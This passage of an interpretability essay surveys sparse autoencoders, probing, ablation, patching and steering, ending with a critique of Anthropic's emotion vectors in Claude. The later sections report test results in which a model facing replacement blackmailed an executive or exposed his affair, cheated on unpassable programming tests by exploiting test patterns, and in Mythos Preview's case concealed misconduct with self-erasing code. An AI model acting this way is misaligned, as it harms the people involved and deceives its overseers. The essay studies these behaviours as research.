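Defenders of SAEs could reply that a concept may correspond to a group of features rather than one. The probes on five features give this some support. The trained SAE's probes were wrong 15% of the time, compared with 20% for the best baseline and 27% for the frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues consider such gaps marginal, and point out that researchers usually name and manipulate features one at a time. They describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

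### Do SAEs of different sizes find the same features?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would reveal a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested whether SAEs find such a set, using eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features.

They first moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some had a close counterpart in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the decoder directions, and could replace it. Others had no counterpart, and adding them tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest features in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

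A larger SAE may be more complete, but its features may also combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature, so that a blue square activates two. With nine, it can give each combination its own feature, so that a blue square activates only one. Training an SAE to use few active features favours the second solution, even though "blue square" isn't one of the basic properties.

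To check whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

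The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is partial, and the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts leave out. Some of the parts are also odd. For example, one part of the feature for the Android operating system was a feature for Californian cities. Since the meta-SAE is itself an SAE, there is no more reason to think its parts are indivisible than to think the original features are.

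Leask and colleagues still think SAEs may be useful, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. This is sensible on the practical reading of the criterion. It also raises few problems on the evidential reading, since a feature for Einstein and a feature for scientists can each be evidence about the same activation, and both claims may be true. On the constitutive reading, however, the list of concepts that GPT-2 represents would change with the size of the SAE. A defender of that reading would have to say which size is right, and Leask and colleagues found no size at which the features were both complete and indivisible.

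## Does the network use what the detector reads?

A probe can pass every test described so far even if the rest of the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Suppose a probe for plural subjects has the direction w, scaled to a length of 1. A researcher wants to know whether a language model uses this direction when it predicts "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

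Ablation removes the direction. The researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 5), then w·h = 7 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with w is 0. If the model now chooses "is" about as often as "are", it needed something that the direction carried. If its choices stay the same, either it ignores the direction or it can get the information from somewhere else.

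Patching copies an activation from one input into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
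3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the component probably helps the model recall where a landmark is. A researcher can also patch a single direction. If h_A comes from the first text and h_B from the second, the patched activation is

h_B + (w·h_A − w·h_B)w

Steering adds a multiple of the direction w to the activation h, giving h + aw, where the researcher chooses the strength a. If this makes "are" more likely after "The key to the cabinet", the direction can influence the choice of verb. But the researcher may have pushed the activation much further than any text would, so this is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

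The tests can give different results for the same direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that adding one direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase the language's identity. The models therefore use the direction, but it is not their only representation of which language to write in.

### Removing grammar from BERT

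According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in networks' activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked how much of this information BERT used to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition was needed because a new probe might still find the property after one direction was ablated. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step. Without any removal, this step was right about 94% of the time.

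| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
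| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries much more accurately than guessing, which scores 59%, yet removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions any worse. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. The result also depends on whether BERT's input includes the words it is predicting, as it did in this experiment. When those words were masked, as in BERT's training, removing the phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

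Removing random directions controls for the damage that any removal does to an activation. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves 30, and word prediction collapses almost regardless of which ones are removed. The drop to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical links. The evidence that it uses the 45 parts of speech is much stronger, because removing the same number of random directions did far less harm.

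Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To test for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct label for each word after the removal and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical links, so removing information about the links had also removed something else. Even full recovery would not quite rule out such damage, because retraining might have compensated for it.

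### Removing neurons from image networks

Researchers had also found that removing the neurons that responded most selectively to one class of picture often did surprisingly little harm to an image network. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that selectivity was only part of the explanation. In each layer of four networks, they divided the neurons into 16 groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. They trained a probe on each group, then set the group's outputs to zero and measured how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

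Neurons that responded much more to other classes than to the target gave accurate probes, since their inactivity helps identify the target, but removing them did not stop the network from recognising it. Removing neurons that were both highly selective and highly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes for pictures of bookcases. The neurons that were best for probing overlapped only partly with those the network needed, which may explain why probes are often useful but unreliable guides to a network.

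### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a network and what affects its output. They studied a vision transformer, which divides a picture into squares and processes a token for each, plus a "CLS" token that it uses to produce its answer. They trained it to count the simple shapes in a picture, from 1 to 10, which it did perfectly. Then they made pairs of pictures, such as one with shapes A and B and one with only A, and patched tokens between them.

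In an early layer, patching shape B into the picture without it raised the count from 1 to 2, as expected, because this effectively adds a shape. In the middle layers, replacing A's token with A's token from the two-shape picture also raised the count to 2, although A was already there. The reverse patch lowered the count from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the picture.

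| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the total count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape A | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Shape A | Final | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The final-layer result for shape A occurs because the network reads its answer from the CLS token. Once attention has stopped copying information from A's token, nothing in that token can affect the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the CLS token has little effect in the middle layers because attention is still writing new information into it.

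The middle-layer result for shape A is harder to interpret. When Huang and Chang patched one shape's token from a picture with four shapes into a picture with one, the count rose to 2 and never to 4. The token might carry something like "there are other shapes", which is enough to turn a 1 into a 2 but not enough for a probe to recover the exact total. If so, a probe for that simpler property might have succeeded, much as linear probes succeeded on Othello-GPT once researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "theirs". The experiment shows that a token can matter even when a probe for one property fails on it, but leaves open whether the network used information that no linear probe could read.

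### Separate circuits for a probe and for the next word

A more recent experiment traced the computation that produces a probe's score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, replaced a language model's MLPs with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. For each text they identified the transcoder features that contributed most to a probe's score, and separately those that contributed most to the model's next token. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two lists, and the features that appeared in both. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

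| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Relevant only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Relevant only to the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Relevant to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a concept and generates text through separate circuits. The toxicity results fit this well, but the choice of features partly guarantees them. If a researcher picks features because they matter to the probe and not to the next token, removing them should affect only the probe, provided the tracing works. The bottom row avoids this problem and shows considerable overlap. For truthfulness, the shared features accounted for much more of the probe's score than the probe-only features did. In a smaller Llama model, removing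 the probe-only features had almost no effect on the truthfulness score.

Looking only at the next token may also miss later effects. A model that has just read an insult in a harassment report might continue with "The platform removed" whether or not it registered the insult. If it did, it might use that information two sentences later.

How well a probe reads a concept and how much the model uses it can also change at different times during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive a model's prediction error was to the directions probes used, compared with those used by probes for random labels. In a one-billion-parameter model, this sensitivity peaked for parts of speech within about the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, then declined but stayed above zero, while the probes'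 performance usually kept rising. Testing a probe only on the finished model would have missed the period when its directions mattered most to the model's predictions.

### Why the best detector can be a poor lever

Researchers often steer with a direction they found by training a probe. This can work badly because the best direction for detection can differ from the difference of means. In the earlier example with two correlated entries, the difference of means points along (1, 0), but the best linear detector points along (1, −0.8).

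Now suppose that later layers express the concept in proportion to the first entry and use the second entry only for punctuation. A push of length 1 has these effects:

| Direction | AUC as a detector | Effect on the concept | Effect on punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |
| Best detector | 0.99 | 0.78 | −0.62 |

The best detector has a weaker effect on the concept than the difference of means does, and it also disturbs the punctuation. But if the later layers instead compute the first entry minus 0.8 times the second, as the best detector does, its effect on the concept rises to 1.28, while that of the difference of means is still 1. Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers compute, so it can't be determined from the activations alone, which are the same in both cases.

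Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two on three language models. Their formula is

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

where Σ is a table of how much the entries vary, singly and together, among texts of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. In the two-entry example, λ = 0 gives the best detector, λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4), and very large values approach the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

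In all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, with 99% to 111% of the effect. The best detectors had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means, so a direction that is a mediocre detector can still be good for changing behaviour.

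### When steering fails, and when it works

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000. But adding the difference between their mean activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A second direction, built from the model's output weights, detected the difference almost as well, although it was about 83° away from the first. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. If such different directions can detect the same thing, finding one of them is weak evidence that the network uses it.

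In one case, detection and control agree in the same model. When asked for JSON, a data format, it always wrapped its answer in the markers that set off computer code. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the opening marker from those for a curly bracket. The resulting direction showed which format the model was about to use, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 (of 26) removed the markers from every answer. This is not very surprising, because they had chosen a direction that raises the probability of a bracket and applied it just before the output. A second direction, which they calculated from activations with and without the markers, was nearly perpendicular to the first.

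Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general explanation of why steering succeeds or fails. For a small push, the change in the total probability P of words that express a concept is approximately

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity measures how much the push changes the output. Alignment, a correlation between −1 and 1, measures whether the change favours words for the concept. Responsiveness depends only on the context and equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of those words before the push. It is 0.5 when P is 50% but 0.01 when P is 0.01%, so a concept that hardly fits the context is hard to promote with any direction.

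In tests on 50 concepts and four model families, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. Shafran and Geva then restricted their probes to high-capacity directions. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%.

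A model may still use a concept even if steering with a probe's direction fails. Many directions may detect the concept well, and the probe may have found one that later layers do not use. The context may also have prevented the output from changing, and some goals may be impossible to achieve by steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a probe for correct answers into a steering direction, but the outputs did not change as intended. The tests were small, and a signal that an answer is wrong need not contain any information about the right one.

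### States the network never enters

Successful interventions can mislead too. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that interventions often put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the activation (0, 1) and replace its first entry with the one from (1, 0), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, even though each entry is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues found such divergence with three common methods, including patching along a difference of means.

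Divergence from the network's normal activations is harmless if the rest of the network ignores it. For example, if the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 does not change the result. Divergence also matters less when the goal is only to control the model, but it is a serious problem for understanding how the model normally works, because the unnatural state may trigger a computation that never happens otherwise.

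Makelov and colleagues show how patching can do this. Imagine activations with two entries. The first differs between texts A and B, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on real texts, but the model would change its answer if it rose to 1. So h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (−1, 0). Now patch B along the diagonal direction w = (0.71, 0.71). Since w·h_A − w·h_B = 1.41, the patched activation is

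(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (0, 1)

The patch changes the model's answer because a difference in an entry the model does not use activates a pathway that is normally dormant. This wrongly suggests that w carries information the model uses. Replacing the whole activation with h_A, which is (1, 0), would have exposed the mistake, because the answer would not have changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the answer the researcher predicted. The direction was in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task they were studying. But DAS also found a genuine direction elsewhere in the same model, which they confirmed by tracing how the model computed and used it. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than patching inside an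 MLP.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models so they would know which of their 1.4 million interventions relied on those pathways. When they ran DAS on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes in a task about "he" and "she" came mostly from those pathways. Measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases. A better test was to force later neurons to stay within their normal ranges and check whether the effect survived.

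Liu and Chen then applied this test to the original models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one task, but only when the search had to avoid the directions most likely to be genuine. These results are reassuring about ordinary interventions, but the test often misses pathways where each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. The danger seems greatest when a researcher trains a direction to produce the desired effect, and smaller when it comes from a probe or a difference of means.

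### Does representation require use?

In the thin sense of "represent", the final-layer tokens for the shapes represent the count because a probe can read it from them. Whether the network also reads the count from them is a separate question about its behaviour. Huang and Chang distinguish the information that is present from the information that is used, and treat the two as complementary.

The thick sense requires the network to use the direction. An unread map is still a map only because somebody made it to be read, and nobody made a direction in a trained network for that purpose. If no later computation depends on the direction, nothing makes it represent the count rather than some other property that correlates with it, and the network would work just as well if it were inaccurate.

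However, requiring use on every input would be too strict. A model may register that a text is toxic and still produce the same next word it would have produced otherwise. A state can still have the function of carrying some information if the network relies on it in other contexts or for later words. Ablation on a single task can therefore show only that the network didn't need the information for that task.

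Changing a direction must also change the output in a way that fits what the direction is said to represent. If a direction represents plural subjects, raising it should make "are" more likely, lowering it should make "is" more likely, and neither change should do much to a sentence whose verb is the same for both, such as "The keys fell". An effect on the output is not enough by itself, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will have some effect. SAEs with random, frozen directions also edited facts more than half the time.

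## What evidence would show that a network represents a concept?

Neither decoding nor intervention settles by itself which concept a network represents, so philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed sets of tests to apply together.

### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes an experiment to test each of the three conditions of the thick sense of "represent": information, use and the possibility of error.

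Suppose that BERT, after training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test the information condition, the researcher trains probes for parts of speech and checks that their average error on new sentences is below some threshold. The other two conditions require interventions on the activation:

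- An "ablate" intervention makes every suitable probe less certain about the word's part of speech. If BERT's output gets worse, BERT was using the information.
- A "correct" intervention moves every suitable probe's prediction towards the true answer. If BERT's output gets better, the activation was misrepresenting the word.

Both interventions must leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Here are some invented numbers for one probe:

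| Activation | Noun | Verb | Uncertainty (entropy) | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 2.32 bits |
| After "ablate" | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| After "correct" | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.15 bits |

The last column is −log₂ of the probability the probe assigns to "noun", which would be 0 if the probe gave the right answer a probability of 1. If the researcher is right about the mistake, BERT should assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical after the "correct" intervention.

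In this example the "ablate" intervention also brings the probe closer to the truth, so BERT's judgement might improve. Harding's definition would then imply that BERT isn't using the information about "waltzes", even though using it caused the mistake. Researchers can avoid this odd result by testing for use on sentences that BERT judges correctly.

The requirement to leave other properties alone is meant to prevent false positives. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If a researcher removes the information about which nouns are plural and this difference disappears, BERT seems to use that information. But the intervention might also have scrambled the information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which would have the same effect. Harding argues that repeatedly removing the directions a linear probe uses, as Elazar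 and colleagues did, doesn't meet the requirement. It can disturb other properties, and it leaves behind whatever a nonlinear probe could still find.

Patching has a different weakness. Copying an activation from another sentence shows what BERT would do if it represented this word as it represents the word in that sentence. The copied activation corrects the mistake only if BERT represents that other word correctly.

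The hardest part of the proposal is deciding which probes are "suitable". They are meant to stand in for the ways later layers might read the activation, and Harding leaves open which ones qualify. In practice, a researcher would train many probes and check the intervention against all of them. The test for representation therefore still depends on how detectors are designed, though no longer on a single detector.

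Harding accepts that representation then becomes a matter of degree, and that the threshold for calling something a representation should depend on what we want to explain. If two properties are so entangled that nobody can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activation represents. This view leaves the disjunction problem unsolved in such cases.

### Four measures from neuroscience

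Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, set out four kinds of evidence that neuroscientists use. In their main example, a person looks at apples while researchers record a brain response r, and then decides whether to eat each one. The researchers want to know whether r represents s, the apple's ripeness, or some other feature n, such as its colour. With H for entropy and I for mutual information, three of the measures are:

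informational sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

informational specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Informational sensitivity is high if one can tell from the response how ripe the apple is. Informational specificity is high if ripeness accounts for most of the variation in the response. Invariance is high if, among equally ripe apples, the other feature has little effect on the response. All three measures range from 0 to 1, and none requires a threshold.

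For example, suppose half the apples are ripe and the response has four equally common states. States A and B occur only with ripe apples, and C and D only with unripe ones. Ripeness has 1 bit of entropy, the response has 2, and they share 1 bit. Informational sensitivity is therefore 1/1 = 1 and informational specificity is 1/2 = 0.5.

The remaining bit could be anything. If A and C occur only when the apple's packaging is red, and B and D only when it is blue, the invariance to packaging is 0. If A and B differ only by random noise, and so do C and D, the invariance is 1. The first two measures are the same in both cases.

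A detector's design can change these figures. If a researcher builds a detector that responds to A and B but not to C and D, its output has an informational specificity of 1. The detector discards the bit unrelated to ripeness without changing anything in the brain.

A language model's whole activation usually identifies the input text. Given a million equally likely texts, half of them about dogs, the activation has about 20 bits of entropy. Its informational sensitivity to "about dogs" is 1 and its informational specificity is only 0.05, and both values are the same for every other property that half the texts have. The measures are useful only for a smaller part of the activation, such as its projection onto one direction, and someone has to choose that part.

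The apples can also raise the same problem as the truth probes trained only on common sayings. If all the red apples are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response that tracks only colour has an informational sensitivity to ripeness of 1. The obvious check is to see whether the response still carries information about ripeness among apples of the same colour:

conditional sensitivity = I(s; r | n) / H(s | n)

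When apples of the same colour are all equally ripe, the formula gives 0/0, so the researchers would need a variety that can be green when ripe. If colour and ripeness were independent, the response's sensitivity to ripeness would fall to 0.

The fourth measure is functionality, or whether later processes use the response. Testing this requires causal evidence, because a brain area can carry information that later processes don't use. For instance, activity might spill over from r into a neighbouring area, which would then carry information about both the apple and the decision without contributing to the decision.

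Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, come close to meeting all four standards. Researchers can tell where a rat is from the combined activity of these cells in its hippocampus, and the cells' responses don't depend on any one sight, sound or smell. When researchers stimulated cells for a location that the rat associated with a reward, the rat behaved as if it were there. The evidence on numbers is more mixed. Cells in the parietal cortex respond to how many things an animal or person sees, but in one study the number they responded to most strongly depended on the size of the items. Those cells might represent a mixture of number and size.

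Harding lists misrepresentation separately, whereas Pohl and colleagues allow for it by not expecting perfect sensitivity. Someone who often misidentifies beeches may still be in a state that is more sensitive to tree species than to any other feature. But "beech or something that looks like one" would score even higher on their measures, so Fodor's argument still applies to them. Pohl and colleagues say they are describing how neuroscientists gather evidence, not what a representation is.

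### Standards for belief

A state must meet more conditions to count as a belief than to count as a representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four. A belief-like state should be accurate about things we can expect the model to know. It should be coherent, so that a probability of 90% for "Paris is the capital of France" goes with about 10% for the negation. It should be uniform, with the same kind of state working across all subjects, including geography and medicine, and the model should use it.

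The early-layer truth probes that ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards would fail the coherence test. A probe could pass the first three tests by tracking what well-informed people think, which is accurate, coherent and applies to every subject. Telling such a probe from one that tracks the model's own beliefs therefore depends largely on the fourth test, because a model that used the state as a belief would rely on it when answering questions and choosing actions.

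### How Anthropic found its emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, provide an unusually thorough case to judge by these standards. They work at Anthropic, an AI company, and studied its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", they found a direction as follows:

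1. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels the emotion. The prompt forbade it to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym.
2. They averaged the activations over each story from its 50th token onwards, and then over all 1,200 stories.
3. They subtracted the average across the different emotions.
4. They took a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions in which its activations varied most, and removed enough of them to account for half the variance.

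Each emotion vector is therefore a difference of means, with the other emotions as the negative examples. The fourth step removes some confounds, because directions along which neutral dialogues vary a lot probably have little to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues still expect some confounds from the stories to remain.

Sofroniew and colleagues then projected other texts onto the vectors. In a large collection of documents, the ones that scored highest for an emotion illustrated it. The vectors also responded to prompts that only imply an emotion, such as one from a user who has lost their savings and received an eviction notice. These results are good evidence of informational sensitivity. Informational specificity is less clear, since the "loving" vector responded to all twelve of these prompts, including one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model was preparing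 a caring answer each time.

### Do the vectors reflect more than vocabulary?

A story written without the word "desperate" can still contain related words such as "bankrupt", "begged" or "last chance". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much can be detected from such associations, using three sets of fixed word vectors, including fastText, all calculated from which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, so no language model processed the stories.

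The original stories were not available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a different model. On new topics, the averaged vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the others with a mean AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification with them was correct 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even directions calculated from the emotions' names alone reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The result also holds for comments written by people, where removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

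Decoding emotions from stories that avoid naming them is weak evidence that Claude represents anything beyond which words go together. The weakness of this evidence doesn't show that Claude lacks such a representation, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves expected that simple word vectors might reproduce their map of the emotions, whose main axes run from unpleasant to pleasant and from low to high intensity.

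Better evidence comes from prompts that differ by only a few words. In one, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, raised the response of the "terrified" vector in later layers, especially just before the model's answer. The average of the prompt's word vectors would hardly change. The user also sounds equally cheerful in both versions, so the user's tone does not explain the increase.

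As with truth probes, the result depends on the layer. In early layers, the vectors responded about equally to someone "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion. In later layers, the response to the negated version was almost zero.

### Preferences and steering

To test whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and calculated an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. An activity's score correlated with the response of the "blissful" vector at 0.71 and with that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, enough on the usual Elo scale to turn an even choice into one that the activity wins 77% of the time. Adding the "hostile"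 vector lowered the scores by an average of 303 points. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering on the scores closely followed the vector's original correlation with them.

This meets the requirement that steering should change behaviour in a direction that fits the label. But the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation, so they may have put the model into states that no text would produce. It is also unclear from this result whether a vector changed the model's attitude to an activity or its estimate of how pleasant the activity is.

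The effects on misconduct required much smaller pushes. In one test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex and learns that it is about to be replaced. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded with blackmail at these rates:

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

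Without steering, the rate was 22%. The added and subtracted vectors were a twentieth as long as a typical activation. Sofroniew and colleagues also used programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts when steered strongly against "desperate" and in about 70% when steered strongly towards it.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect of "desperate" can't come from unpleasantness alone. But similar emotions have similar vectors, so adding "desperate" also raises the projection onto vectors such as "panicked". Harding would want those other projections held constant before we attribute the effect to desperation in particular. Subtracting a vector can push an activation past neutral to the opposite extreme, so it is not quite an "ablate" intervention. With strong steering against "calm", the model often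 told the whole company about the affair instead of attempting blackmail.

Some of these effects might come from the words that a vector promotes. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another research group found that steering along the axis of emotional intensity changed how often smaller models refused requests. The group proposed that the words of a typical refusal are unpleasant and low in intensity, so steering makes them more or less likely. This explanation is plausible for refusals, which often begin with stock phrases, but it fits the cheating less well. Sofroniew and colleagues describe an example in which steering towards "desperate" led the model to write code that exploited a pattern in the tests, with no visibly emotional language.

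### Whose emotion is it?

The emotion vectors respond to whichever emotion matters at the current token, regardless of who has it. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector rose sharply when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep the affair secret. It rose again when the model, as Alex, weighed its options. The model distinguishes the speaker's emotions from the other person's using nearly perpendicular directions, but neither set is specific to Claude or the user. The same directions appeared when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2".

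Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character might have even while talking about something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. On new dialogues of these kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with 7% for guessing. This result meets the detector-response criterion. But when they ran the probe on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring texts contained little recognisable emotion, and even those scores were very low. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data, which seems right.

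The label "desperate" is therefore too strong if it means that Claude is desperate. The evidence supports something more like "desperation is relevant to this part of the text". It also supports the claim that this signal affects what the model does when its own character would be the desperate one. Sofroniew and colleagues call such effects "functional emotions" and say that they do not imply subjective experience.

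### Desperation or a shortage of options?

Even this more modest label might name the wrong concept. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model might represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched. The "desperate" vector would then respond because people tend to describe such situations in the language of desperation.

Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. While that model was failing to prove an unprovable statement, its "desperate" vector rose. The vector fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction with a wrong proof is hard to explain if the vectors track emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong proofs, so the observation is also consistent with the vectors tracking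 emotions.

Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate while it cheated. It did not on the programming task, but in the blackmail test the same vector made the model's reasoning sound increasingly frantic. Peiris writes that steering towards desperation changed the style of the output but not the outcome, which is the reverse of what happened on the programming task.

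Peiris proposes an experiment on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its misconduct, for instance by writing code that erased itself. Anthropic's report analyses these episodes with SAE features such as concealment and avoiding suspicion, but gives no results for the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while those features were active, a monitor based on emotions could miss this kind of misconduct. That would be important to know, but it wouldn't settle what the "desperate" vector represents, because a vector that does represent desperation should also stay flat when a character calmly covers its tracks.

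A contrast set would address that question more directly, because emotions and situations can come apart:

| | Few options left | Many options left |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | A tenant with no money and an eviction notice | A millionaire frantic about losing a small bet |
| Not desperate | A dying man at peace with his fate | A tourist choosing a café |

Most of the stories that Anthropic used probably fall into the top left cell, since desperate characters usually have few options. If the vector represents desperation, it should respond to the millionaire and not to the dying man. If it represents a lack of options, it should do the opposite. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, this comparison measures the vector's sensitivity to emotion conditional on the situation. A researcher could then remove the part of the vector that tracks the situation, steer with the remainder, and check whether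 cheating still increases.

The study also lacks a clear test of misrepresentation. One could look for prompts where activation of the "terrified" vector stays low despite a dangerous dose and the model answers cheerfully. If raising the activation to its usual level for dangerous doses produced a suitable warning and changed little else, the low activation would count as a mistake about the danger. A similar test for "desperate" would need an independent standard for when the vector should activate, and the two hypotheses imply different standards.

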